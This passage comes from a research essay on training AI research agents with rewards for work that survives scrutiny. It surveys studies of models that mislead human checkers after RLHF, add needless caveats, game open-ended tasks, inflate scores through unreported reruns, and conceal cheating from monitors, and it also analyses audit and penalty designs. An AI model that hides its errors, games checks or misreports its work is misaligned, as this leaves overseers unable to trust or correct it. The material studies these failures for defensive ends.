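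Lee and colleagues call the failure to find the trick "largely structural". The agent saw its scores but not how many claims it had made, and it had at most 38 attempts to notice a connection between the two. The scoring program also tested some claims together, so deleting one could leave the score unchanged. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so higher scores couldn't reinforce a habit of writing shorter explanations, as they can in reinforcement learning. So we can't conclude from this result whether a model trained on this score would learn to make fewer claims.

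In another experiment, the agent could test up to four features with the checker before submitting a design. On four of the six datasets, it made fewer claims and a larger share passed. On Madelon the number of claims fell from 25.6 to 14.8, although most of the other changes were within the noise. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the explanation's score on fresh data fell by half. A cap on the scores of small designs may explain part of that fall. Still, when the agent can test claims first, a higher pass rate may mean only that it dropped the ones that failed.

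### Training on human approval

In all these experiments, a program does the checking. When people do it, a model can also get more reward by making its errors harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve.

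In one experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model on programming problems. People in a pilot study had judged programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training, with ten minutes for each. Their approval rate was 14 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, though correctness had barely improved. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

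This directly measures a fall in *d*. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students rejected 70% of the incorrect programs written before training and 52% of those written after it, even though they put slightly more effort into checking the latter. The trained model's incorrect programs were less readable, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, and they often passed every test that a student wrote. A model rewarded for passing the full set of tests misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the weak reward was the cause. Rewarding legible solutions would presumably raise *d*.

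A second experiment used questions about long passages and gave people three minutes to judge each answer. After the model was trained using a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences, people rejected 30% of its wrong answers, down from 53%. The model became better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping its arguments consistent. The experiments used seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 and tight time limits, so the exact figures may not hold for current models or careful reviewers.

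A later result from Chen, Asai and colleagues is broadly similar. When they trained Qwen3 models on another language model's ratings of overall quality, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for the larger model and from 66.2% to 68.1% for the smaller one. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. However, errors on short questions became slightly less common, and nobody tested whether people found the remaining errors harder to spot.

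Human approval also discourages caution. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or assertively, and compared crowdworkers' judgements with their own more careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the cautious answers contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and claimed less. Ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), and a refusal lowered them more than any other fault.

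Training on such ratings can reward a model for sounding certain and for answering every question. Hosking and colleagues found some signs that RLHF makes models more assertive, but they compared models from different companies, and those models also differed in other ways.

This complicates the prediction that a survival reward leads to vague writing. A model does best by claiming less if a checker goes through every claim, but if its readers are hurried, confident wording may lower *d* because they are less likely to question it. A research agent could face both kinds of reader, and might learn to state its main result boldly while leaving out the details that a specialist could test.

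### Quick checks and slow flags

A claim checker returns a verdict within seconds or minutes, and Wang and colleagues used at least 35,000 scored answers in 140 training steps. That many research papers would cost about $40 million at the FARS price of $1,120 each, and corrections to them would take time to arrive. Choosing between a few finished agents requires far fewer verdicts, so slow flags are more likely to influence that choice than to train a model directly.

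A claim checker also examines every claim, whereas readers find only some of a paper's errors. Under the all-or-nothing rule, adding a claim with a 5% chance of being wrong to an otherwise sound answer lowers the expected reward by 0.05. If readers would flag such an error only 10% of the time, the reduction is only 0.005. A research agent penalized only when readers eventually flag an error therefore has a much weaker reason to cut claims than these models had. It has more to gain from keeping a claim and making it hard to test or adding a caveat, and counting claims would not reveal either change.

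The two kinds of checking also treat unfamiliar claims differently. Many claim checkers fail any claim for which they find no support, even if it is true. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers compared one such checker's verdicts on 300 claims with their own. They agreed with about 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. This kind of checker pushes a model towards well-documented facts, whereas a survival reward pushes it towards little-studied topics, because a claim passes unless somebody shows that it is wrong.

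## How do AI research systems respond to reviewers?

Claim checkers test one statement at a time, so a model can satisfy them by dropping statements. Reviewers read a whole argument and object to parts of it. A writer can answer an objection with a new experiment or a corrected claim, but adding caveats takes far less work. If language models already add caveats when they expect a reviewer, a reward for surviving scrutiny would only have to make that habit more common.

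Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, looked for the habit using 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. The papers all predated ChatGPT, so no chatbot had helped write them. Twelve models rewrote each paragraph, seeing only its text and a phrase about where it appeared in the paper. The standard prompt described the paper as a submission to a leading conference and asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review.

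### Counting unsupported caveats

An ungrounded qualification is a caveat that nothing in the material given to the writer supports. To count them, Liao and colleagues had a language model compare each sentence of a rewrite with the original paragraph. It counted statements that the results don't show something, doubts that the original doesn't raise, and restrictions to "the evaluated settings" that don't say which settings. It generally didn't count limitations that the authors had already admitted. The rate is

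*R* = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification) / (words in the text)

To test the counting, the researchers planted 441 sentences of known kinds in the original paragraphs. Among these, the model recognised 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and mistook 6% of the claims and genuine limitations for ungrounded qualifications.

The same model tracked what happened to the authors' 482 claims. A rewrite softens a claim if it makes the claim more tentative or confines it to the tested settings. It retracts a claim if it says the claim is false, has not been established, or holds only in a narrower version.

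The table compares a request to polish the paragraph with the request to make it hold up under review. The last two columns describe the rewrites for review. The authors' own paragraphs had a rate of 0.04.

| Writer | Rate when polishing | Rate when revising for review | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
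| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

When they only had to polish, all the models wrote ungrounded qualifications at close to the authors' rate. When revising for review, GPT-6 Astra wrote about one per hundred words and retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. OpenAI's older models did this much less, and Anthropic's and DeepSeek's hardly did it at all. Grok 4.7 came close to GPT-5.5, mostly because of its discussion paragraphs.

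Training may not explain all of the difference between developers, because the GPT models from 5.1 onwards ran with high reasoning effort while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking. Each model also wrote only one version of each paragraph.

### What sets the caveats off

Liao and colleagues then varied the request. Asking for a revision that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect. Even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added caveats, and GPT-6 Astra retracted 9.5% of the authors' claims. When asked to maximise the paper's chances of acceptance, GPT-6 Astra retracted only 0.8%. It may have kept more of the claims because a paper has to contribute something to be accepted.

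Any request to check the claims seems to produce most of this effect, though, whether or not it mentions reviewers. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0.77 when Liao and colleagues asked for a paragraph that would hold up under review, 0.61 when they asked for a "scientifically accurate" one, and 0.39 when they asked it to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted. It retracted about as many claims with the first prompt as with the second. But the second and third prompts still told the model that the paper was going to a leading conference, so it had some reason to expect reviewers.

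In another experiment, each model wrote a critical review of the paragraph, revised the paragraph in response, and repeated this twice. After one round, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. One paper's authors had written that their network had better stability properties. The revision read "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

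These paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length, whereas the models trained to avoid wrong statements usually wrote less. Even so, 24% to 30% of the original claims were gone by the third round, depending on the model. Liao and colleagues read 12 of the missing claims. The model had replaced about a third of them with disclaimers, and about half had disappeared as the paragraphs turned into definitions and statements of scope.

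The instructions for these rounds ruled out new experiments, results and analyses, so the models could answer criticism only by changing the wording, and some retreat from the original claims was inevitable. The difference between the GPT models and Claude is more informative, because they all worked under the same restriction.

### Were the caveats needed?

The rest of a paper may justify a doubt that the original paragraph doesn't raise, so two PhD students read the full papers and judged what GPT-6 Astra had done to 58 claims when it addressed reviewers' likely concerns. They didn't know which model or prompt had produced the rewrites. The sample included all 46 claims that the tracking model had marked as retracted.

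Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all four changes to claims that both considered supported were unnecessary.

The students counted fewer changes as retractions than the tracking model had, and agreed on only 18. Eight of these were of overstated or contradicted claims, another eight were of explanations that the paper's results neither confirmed nor refuted, and none was of a supported claim. Both students judged 13 of the 18 retractions warranted and one unnecessary. For example, GPT-6 Astra was right to withdraw the authors' explanation that a result was due to input length, because their paper never separated length from the datasets' other characteristics.

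GPT-6 Astra was wrong about a paper on summaries for lay readers. It wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". But the authors had written that the summaries from one journal, *eLife*, simplified the research more, and their readability scores confirmed it.

The added caveats were less useful than the retractions. The students also judged 60 ungrounded qualifications, 36 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 16 were warranted, 3 were wrong and 36 were redundant. A careful reader would learn nothing new from the redundant ones, often because the authors had already been cautious enough.

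Withdrawing an overstated claim lowers the error probability *e*, as a developer would want. A redundant caveat probably doesn't change *e* or the detection probability *d* by much, since a careful reader would still take the paper to make the same claim and test it the same way. The caveat could give the authors an excuse if the claim failed the test, but we can't tell how often from this study, because Liao and colleagues measured whether the source supported a caveat, not whether the caveat made the claim harder to refute.

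It's also unclear what in the models' training causes the habit. OpenAI might have rewarded caution, directly or by accident. Newer models might also be better at noticing overclaiming and apply the same suspicion to sound claims.

### AI reviewers prefer the caveats

The habit could spread if it leads to better reviews. Liao and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score the paragraphs from 1 to 10. Both gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns than to polished versions by the same writer. The average gain in overall quality was between 0.69 and 1.29 points, depending on the writer.

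Those rewrites differed from the polished versions in many ways. To isolate the effect of the caveats, Liao and colleagues had Grok 4.7 delete only the qualifying words from 144 of them. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on average (95% interval 0.70 to 0.95), and the soundness score fell by 1.12. The reviewers complained that the trimmed versions made broad claims or didn't discuss limitations.

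Part of this drop may be justified, because about a quarter of the deleted caveats were warranted if the students' sample is typical. The reviewers were also told to judge whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which favours narrow claims. Deleting the caveats also shortened the text by about a fifth. The overall score fell by 0.41 in the third of pairs that lost the fewest words and by 1.24 in the third that lost the most. Deleting the same number of ordinary words from other paragraphs would show how much of the effect is due to length.

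A developer who used these reviewers to choose between drafts would still tend to choose the ones with more caveats. Training a model to prefer its highest-scoring drafts, as *CycleResearcher* did, would probably lead it to add even more. This could happen even if the reviewers complained about too much caution. Among a GPT model's rewrites that the reviewers called overly cautious, those that addressed reviewers' concerns received average overall scores of 6.5 to 6.8, compared with 5.7 to 5.8 for polished versions.

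People reacted differently. Four PhD students in computer science read GPT-6 Astra's versions of 20 paragraphs and rated the polished versions easier to read than the versions for reviewers (5.75 versus 5.05 out of 7). To them, the authors also seemed less certain in the versions for reviewers (3.38 versus 4.35 out of 5). The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so there is no sign that the caveats hid the authors' claims, though the questions may have been too easy to reveal a problem.

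### Agents that could run more experiments

The models that revised single paragraphs could not collect new evidence, but the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues could. The researchers took one research question from each of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling a language model's personality by editing its weights, and the other was about detecting when changes in incoming data have made a model for tabular data less accurate. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

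The agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF and a review form. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised, such as hand-picked examples. The agents mostly responded to criticism of their methods by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even though both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

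In its last review of the personality paper, the AI reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". David Africa, who co-wrote the original study, called the paper "dense and heavily hedged" and scored it 2 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the study on tables, gave the other paper a 1.

The caveats didn't remove the biggest overclaim. The agent working on tables tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", but also found the paper commendably honest and thought it sometimes overstated its limitations. The AI reviewer had raised the same objection but listed it among many minor ones, and Kirgis and colleagues think the agents gave all the objections similar weight.

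The agents sometimes ran tests that could undermine their results. After a bad review, the agent working on personality ran the further experiments the reviewer had demanded. A later comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim, and the agent reported this. The other agent got a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, but it checked the statistics and found a mistake.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the raw record of their work and found no significant reward hacking, which they define as getting a high score by misrepresenting the evidence. They were surprised that the agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it before the final draft. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question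 about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

The agent also supplied code for every result in its paper, with a single script to reproduce them all. It may have shared this evidence in response to reviewers. The agents knew that a NeurIPS rubric would decide their grade, and the form that the human experts filled in lists poor reproducibility as a possible reason for rejection.

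The finding of no reward hacking depends partly on the definition, which covers only attractive claims without support, so an agent that retreats to safe, uninteresting claims doesn't count. Some collaborators thought settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, and Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

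Hedging didn't persuade the agents' own reviewer, although one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' reviewer could see that the experiments were weak, whereas reviewers in the single-paragraph tests were told to assume that the rest of the paper was competent. Caveats may therefore help more when the reviewer sees less of the work, but two papers are far too few to establish that.

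### More gaming on open-ended tasks

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a good deal of gaming in a larger and quite different set of tasks. In the first experiment, 17 models each attempted 38 tasks, with a limit of one hour or 40 steps per attempt. The instructions set a score to reach and neither suggested cheating nor forbade it. An evaluator then read the full record of each attempt, aided by automatic checks for actions such as opening a file of hidden answers or altering the grading program.

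Eighteen of the tasks were narrow programming problems that required working software, and the models gamed 2.9% of them. The other 20 were more open-ended research tasks, in which a model could make claims that might leave little trace in its code. The models gamed 30.5% of those. The evaluator found 105 cases in all, and every model gamed at least three tasks.

Models may cheat more when cheating is harder to detect, which would explain the tenfold gap, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways that could produce it.

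Some of the open-ended tasks were easy to game. In one, the model had to certify another model's performance, and every model that attempted it designed its own evaluation and then graded itself. If all 17 models attempted it, this task accounts for 17 of the 105 cases. In another, the models trained on the test labels, and in a third they exploited a lenient rule for combining scores. Tasks that require a program to run correctly and quickly offer fewer shortcuts of this kind.

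The tasks may also have differed in how easily a model could succeed honestly. A model that can write the required software has no reason to cheat, but one that can't honestly reach the target score in an hour may do so. The evaluator's judgements may also be less certain for open-ended research, where cheating is harder to distinguish from a poor choice of method than it is in a program with a fixed specification. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, believes that the prompts and the exact wording of task instructions influence how often it observes cheating.

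Huang and colleagues could also identify when the gaming began in 51 attempts. In half of these, it began at least 71% of the way through. In 27 of the 51, the model had noticed something that made gaming possible, such as exposed answer labels. In the other 24, the idea appeared in the model's own reasoning. Opportunity probably explains much of the gaming, but not all of it.

Detectability could still have an effect. To measure it, someone could give models the same task twice and change only how much of their work a reviewer will see. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the evaluator saw all of the models' work, and the models couldn't change that.

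### Inflated results and unreported reruns

Overstatement, the opposite failure from excessive caution, appeared when agents had a number to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent paper they had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models' write-ups implied that they had succeeded.

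Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best result. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this can make a useless method look good. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

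Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measurements, while GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but they left out the facts that would have let a reader see how little the agents had achieved.

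In this case, agents withheld information that a critic would need, since a reader who doesn't know about the reruns can't allow for them. An AI reviewer working from the write-up might not notice the omission, because the planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions. Epoch AI's researchers could see what was missing because they had the transcripts. Owen and Bye say it's unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The agents were trying to raise a score, and nobody had rewarded them for avoiding correction.

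A model can be overcautious in one task and overconfident in another. GPT-6 Astra, which added the most caveats to other people's paragraphs, also took Epoch AI's test. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method of the recent paper, which it had probably seen in training. Its write-up didn't mention the method or that the work was based on anything that already existed.

Serious problems in agents' papers seem to be common. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, a team from the university and US national laboratories assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114 (84%). Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. Some defects may not affect a paper's conclusion, but an agent with an error rate anywhere near 84% has much more to gain from being hard to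 check than an accurate agent does.

### Which of these habits a survival reward would spread

No developer is known to have trained these systems with a reward for research that survives scrutiny over the long run. The experiments therefore show habits that such a reward could select for, but they don't show it doing so. The reward would also affect some habits differently from others.

A reward for surviving scrutiny would favour leaving out the reruns. An inflated score looks the same as a real improvement, and someone would probably have to repeat the training to flag it. Supplying complete code, as Kirgis and colleagues' agent did, would lower the expected reward because it gives critics more to examine. The NeurIPS form gives agents a reason to share code, but a reward based only on survival would not.

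Overselling would fare worse. A survival reward should discourage an agent from presenting an old method as new wherever some readers know the earlier work and could flag it. It should also encourage a model to withdraw overstated claims, which is a benefit. But an agent would lose nothing by adding redundant caveats or softening well-supported claims. GPT-6 Astra held back from retracting claims when the goal was acceptance, but it would have no such reason to keep them if the only goal were to avoid flags.

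These experiments can't show whether agents would drift towards obscure topics, because people always chose the paragraph, question or task. The closest result is that Kirgis and colleagues' agents narrowed their hypotheses, but a narrow hypothesis isn't necessarily one that few people can check. An experiment to test for this drift would have to let agents choose their own questions, reward some of them for clean records, and compare how many competent readers each group's topics have.

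## How can a reward allow for unequal scrutiny?

Under a survival reward, System B beat the more accurate System A because readers found 60% of A's errors and only 10% of B's. A developer who knew these percentages could estimate each system's total errors by dividing the number found by the fraction that readers find. Without them, the developer could pay for audits of some papers or lower the reward for papers with missing evidence.

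### Dividing flags by the detection rate

Readers flag a share *ed* of a system's papers, so dividing that share by *d* gives the error rate:

A: 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10

B: 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30

If the reward is 1 minus this corrected rate, A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.70, the same as under a reward for correctness.

The correction depends on knowing *d*, and a wrong value does the most harm when *d* is low. If the developer believes readers find 20% of B's errors, B's estimated error rate is 0.15. At 30% it is 0.10, the same as A's, and above 30% B looks better than A.

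Chance also affects the corrected error rates. Among 100 of B's papers, readers flag three on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The correction divides by 0.10, which magnifies that variation tenfold, so B's estimated error rate has a standard error of about 0.17, compared with 0.04 for A's. The correction is still worth making, because with 100 papers from each system it reduces the chance that the comparison favours B from about four in five to about one in nine. But reducing B's standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,160 papers.

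The division magnifies false alarms as well. Suppose readers wrongly flag 2% of correct papers from either system. B's flag rate rises to 4.4%, and dividing by 0.10 gives an error rate of 44%. A developer who knows the false-alarm rate *f* can remove this bias with a slightly longer formula:

*e* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

An average *d* can also mislead. Suppose half of B's papers are open, with errors in 10% of them, and readers find 18% of those errors. The other half are closed, with errors in 50%, and readers find 2% of those errors. B still has errors in 30% of its papers, and the average of the two detection rates is still 10%. But readers now flag only 1.4% of the papers, so dividing by the average *d* gives an error rate of 14% instead of 30%. The developer needs a separate *d* for each kind of paper.

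This matters even more during training. An agent loses *ed* divided by the developer's estimate of *d*. The agent gains nothing by hiding errors if the estimate falls whenever *d* does, but if the estimate is last month's figure or an average over many topics, the agent keeps the whole gain from making a paper harder to check. For System B, that gain is ten times as large as under the uncorrected reward, because the developer divides every flag by 0.10.

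A low detection rate does less harm when errors escape at random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a 2026 paper on training models to write programs, reports a peak test score of 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected 5% of good programs and wrongly accepted 5% of bad ones. The peak was 0.869 with both rates at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, when the verdicts carried no information. Most of these figures come from a single run, but they suggest that training can tolerate many random mistakes. A research agent, however, can change which mistakes the checkers make by withholding its data, an option the model in the experiment didn't have.

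### Planting errors to measure detection

A developer can estimate *d* by planting errors in papers, giving the papers to the usual checkers and counting how many errors they find. Litvak did this with AI reviewers, using a list of 62 types of error, from faulty statistics to unsupported causal claims. The first set of errors was too basic to distinguish between the models. Litvak made the test harder by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

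Even 100 planted errors give only a rough estimate of *d* when *d* is low. If checkers find ten of them, the 95% interval for *d* runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. B's error rate could then be from 17% to 54%, even if the developer knew B's flag rate was exactly 3%.

Litvak suggests applying the correction to each type of error separately. If reviewers catch 10% of the errors of some type, there are probably ten times as many as they have found. Litvak doubts that this would work yet, because for any type that nobody catches, such as the omissions that every system missed, the developer would be dividing zero by zero.

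Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Someone who plants an error usually changes only one passage. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of an abstract altered to report a 2.5× speed-up when the results still say 2.25×. In another, an altered sentence says that the researchers trained and tested on the same data, although the set-up section describes separate sets. A checker can catch both by comparing passages. But when a researcher miscodes a variable, the mistake affects every table, and the abstract matches the tables. If checkers found 40% of the planted errors in B's papers and 10% of the real ones, the division would give B an error rate of 7.5%, and B would beat A again.

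Published tests hint at such a gap but don't establish its size. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models planted errors that invalidated a paper's claims, and GPT-5 located 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the models and scoring rules differed. In work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), the economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several AI models to check four published theory papers with known errors. None located a true error without substantial human guidance.

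Newer models are far better at finding errors on some tests. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built a benchmark for errors in AI-written economics papers in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026). Detection rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with a model released in July 2026. The 99% applies to papers with a single error, and detection falls when a paper contains several. A developer who plants one error per paper could therefore overestimate *d* for a careless system, whose papers are more likely to contain other errors.

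Planted errors are a much better measure of how checkable a paper is than of how much attention it gets. To test whether ordinary readers would notice an error, a developer would have to publish false papers and wait. In practice the developer hires checkers, who read whatever they are given. Suppose hired checkers find half the errors in B's papers, but only one in five of those papers would ordinarily get a careful reader. The *d* that produced B's flags is then half of one-fifth, or 0.10, while the planted errors give 0.50. Dividing B's flag rate by 0.50 gives an error rate of 6%, when dividing by 0.10 would give 30%.

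### Watching for a fall in detection

A developer who doubts the exact figure for *d* can still track whether it changes. Suppose A's flag rate falls from 6% to 3% during training. If checkers still find 60% of planted errors, A's error rate has probably fallen from 10% to 5%. If they now find only 30%, the error rate hasn't changed, and more papers survive only because they are harder to check. This comparison works even if planted errors are easier to find than real ones, as long as the two become harder to find together.

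With 100 planted errors at each stage, a drop from 60% to 30% would stand out, but a drop from 60% to 55% could easily be random variation. The developer would need about 1,500 errors at each stage for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller drop, so many small drops could add up before anyone was sure of the first.

The checkers may change too. AI reviewers have improved so fast that they might keep finding 60% of errors even as the papers became harder to check. To allow for this, the developer can also plant errors in the agent's old papers and give old and new papers to the same checkers. This test should be kept out of the reward, because an agent whose penalty shrank as measured detection rose could learn to make the planted kinds of error easy to find, perhaps by printing every number twice, while the kinds it makes itself stayed hidden.

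### Random audits with a penalty

An audit is a thorough check, with access to data and code, of work that the evaluator chooses. Audits supply information that flags can't. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that feedback from an imperfect checker can't by itself guarantee control over reward hacking, and adds audits that reveal whether selected answers are correct.

Suppose auditors check 5% of papers at random and find 80% of the errors in them. Each time they find one, the system loses *F*, measured in units of the reward for one surviving paper. The average reward becomes

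1 − *ed* − 0.05 × 0.80 × *eF*

This is 0.94 − 0.004*F* for A and 0.97 − 0.012*F* for B. A overtakes B when 0.008*F* is greater than 0.03, that is, when *F* is greater than 3.75. The developer doesn't need to know *d* to run the audits, because an audit doesn't depend on who else reads the paper.

A penalty *F* of 3.75 ranks the two systems correctly, but it gives B more reason to make its errors harder to detect than to make fewer of them. Lowering B's error rate by one percentage point raises its reward by *d* + 0.04*F* points, or 0.25, while lowering its detection rate by one percentage point raises it by 0.30. Lowering the error rate raises the reward more only when *F* exceeds 5, or 7.5 if B's detection rate has already fallen to nearly zero.

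The idea that a large penalty can make up for rare checks goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime and punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises Becker's argument that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. If deterrence depends only on that chance multiplied by the penalty, auditing 1% of papers with a penalty of 18.75 deters as well as auditing 5% with a penalty of 3.75. Since audits cost money and raising the penalty in a reward function is free, the developer would seem to do best with very few audits and a very large penalty.

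Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training rewarded the model for high scores from an automated judge that it could fool. An audit replaced that judge's score with one from two better judges and penalized the model if the first score had been much too high. Wang and colleagues varied how often audits happened but kept the expected penalty constant. Independent judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with audits of 2% of answers and a penalty of 50, and 71.4% with audits of 20% and a penalty of 5.

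So frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because when fines are rare and huge, the few answers that receive one can dominate a training update. Unlike Becker's offender, who knows the odds in advance, a model in training learns only from the fines it happens to receive. Frequent audits also gave the model more scores from the better judges, though replacing scores without a fine, at a 5% audit rate, raised the preference rate only to 68.0%.

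### When the penalty is too small, or too noisy

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far random audits can fall short. In its experiment, a four-billion-parameter model could pass a programming problem by solving it or by writing its own test, which the grader then ran. A passing program earned a reward of 3.5, and a well-formed failure earned 0.5. A stricter check covered about a third of the passing programs, and a program caught cheating received −2.5. When Li and colleagues picked individual programs at random for this check, the model cheated in about half of all attempts late in training, up from a quarter at the start.

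A likely reason is that a cheating program that escapes detection two thirds of the time scores about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure. Cheating would score less on average than failing honestly only if a caught program scored below about −5.6.

Li and colleagues tried a penalty of that size on a second task, arithmetic puzzles. They set it by dividing by the audit probability. This is the same correction as dividing flags by *d*, except that the developer chose the probability and so knew it exactly. With an audit probability of 28%, a caught cheat scored −5.94. The penalty reduced cheating, but the trained models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new puzzles than models trained with a smaller penalty and a better choice of what to audit.

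Checking the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed worked better. Because training compares attempts at the same problem, it most strongly reinforces a cheat that passes when nearly all the other attempts fail. On the programming task, the same rule nearly eliminated cheating with about half as many checks as random selection. A developer training a research agent might similarly audit the one attempt that reports success where the others report failure.

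But an agent may learn any fixed rule for choosing audits. In one version of Wang and colleagues' experiment, audits covered every answer on which two judges disagreed by more than a threshold. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, an excess of 3.7%. The difference from training with random audits could be due to chance, and the targeted audits still worked about as well per check.

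*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a middle course, where the chance of an audit depends on what the agent reports. An agent that makes a false report gains extra reward but risks a penalty. To remove the temptation, the chance of an audit has to be at least the extra reward divided by the penalty. If a positive finding earns 1, an honest null result earns 0.4 and the penalty is 6, the developer needs to audit at least 10% of positive findings.

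### Larger penalties pay for more evasion

Becker assumes that the authorities set the chance of detection. In Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), offenders can spend resources to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. Because avoidance uses up resources, the best fine isn't necessarily the highest possible one.

A research agent faces the same choice if it can affect how much the auditors find. In the example, B saves 0.05*eF* for each percentage point it takes off the auditors' 80% success rate, so doubling the penalty doubles what B gains by evading audits.

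Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works this out for AI training. An agent can cheat openly or pay a cost *c* to conceal it. A monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with the lower probability *d*ₖ. A caught agent loses its reward of 1 and pays a further fine *φ*. Concealed cheating then pays better than open cheating when

(1 + *φ*)(*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ) > *c*

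Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, and concealment costs 0.6. Without a fine, the left-hand side is 0.5, so concealment isn't worth the cost. With a fine equal to the reward, it rises to 1.0, and concealment is worth it. A still larger fine can make concealed cheating unprofitable too, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. In one of Hochberg's examples, that fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. A moderate fine can therefore do the most harm, because it makes concealment worthwhile without making it too risky. Hochberg's agent works honestly on tasks it is confident it can solve, so the danger is greatest on hard tasks.

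### What auditors need

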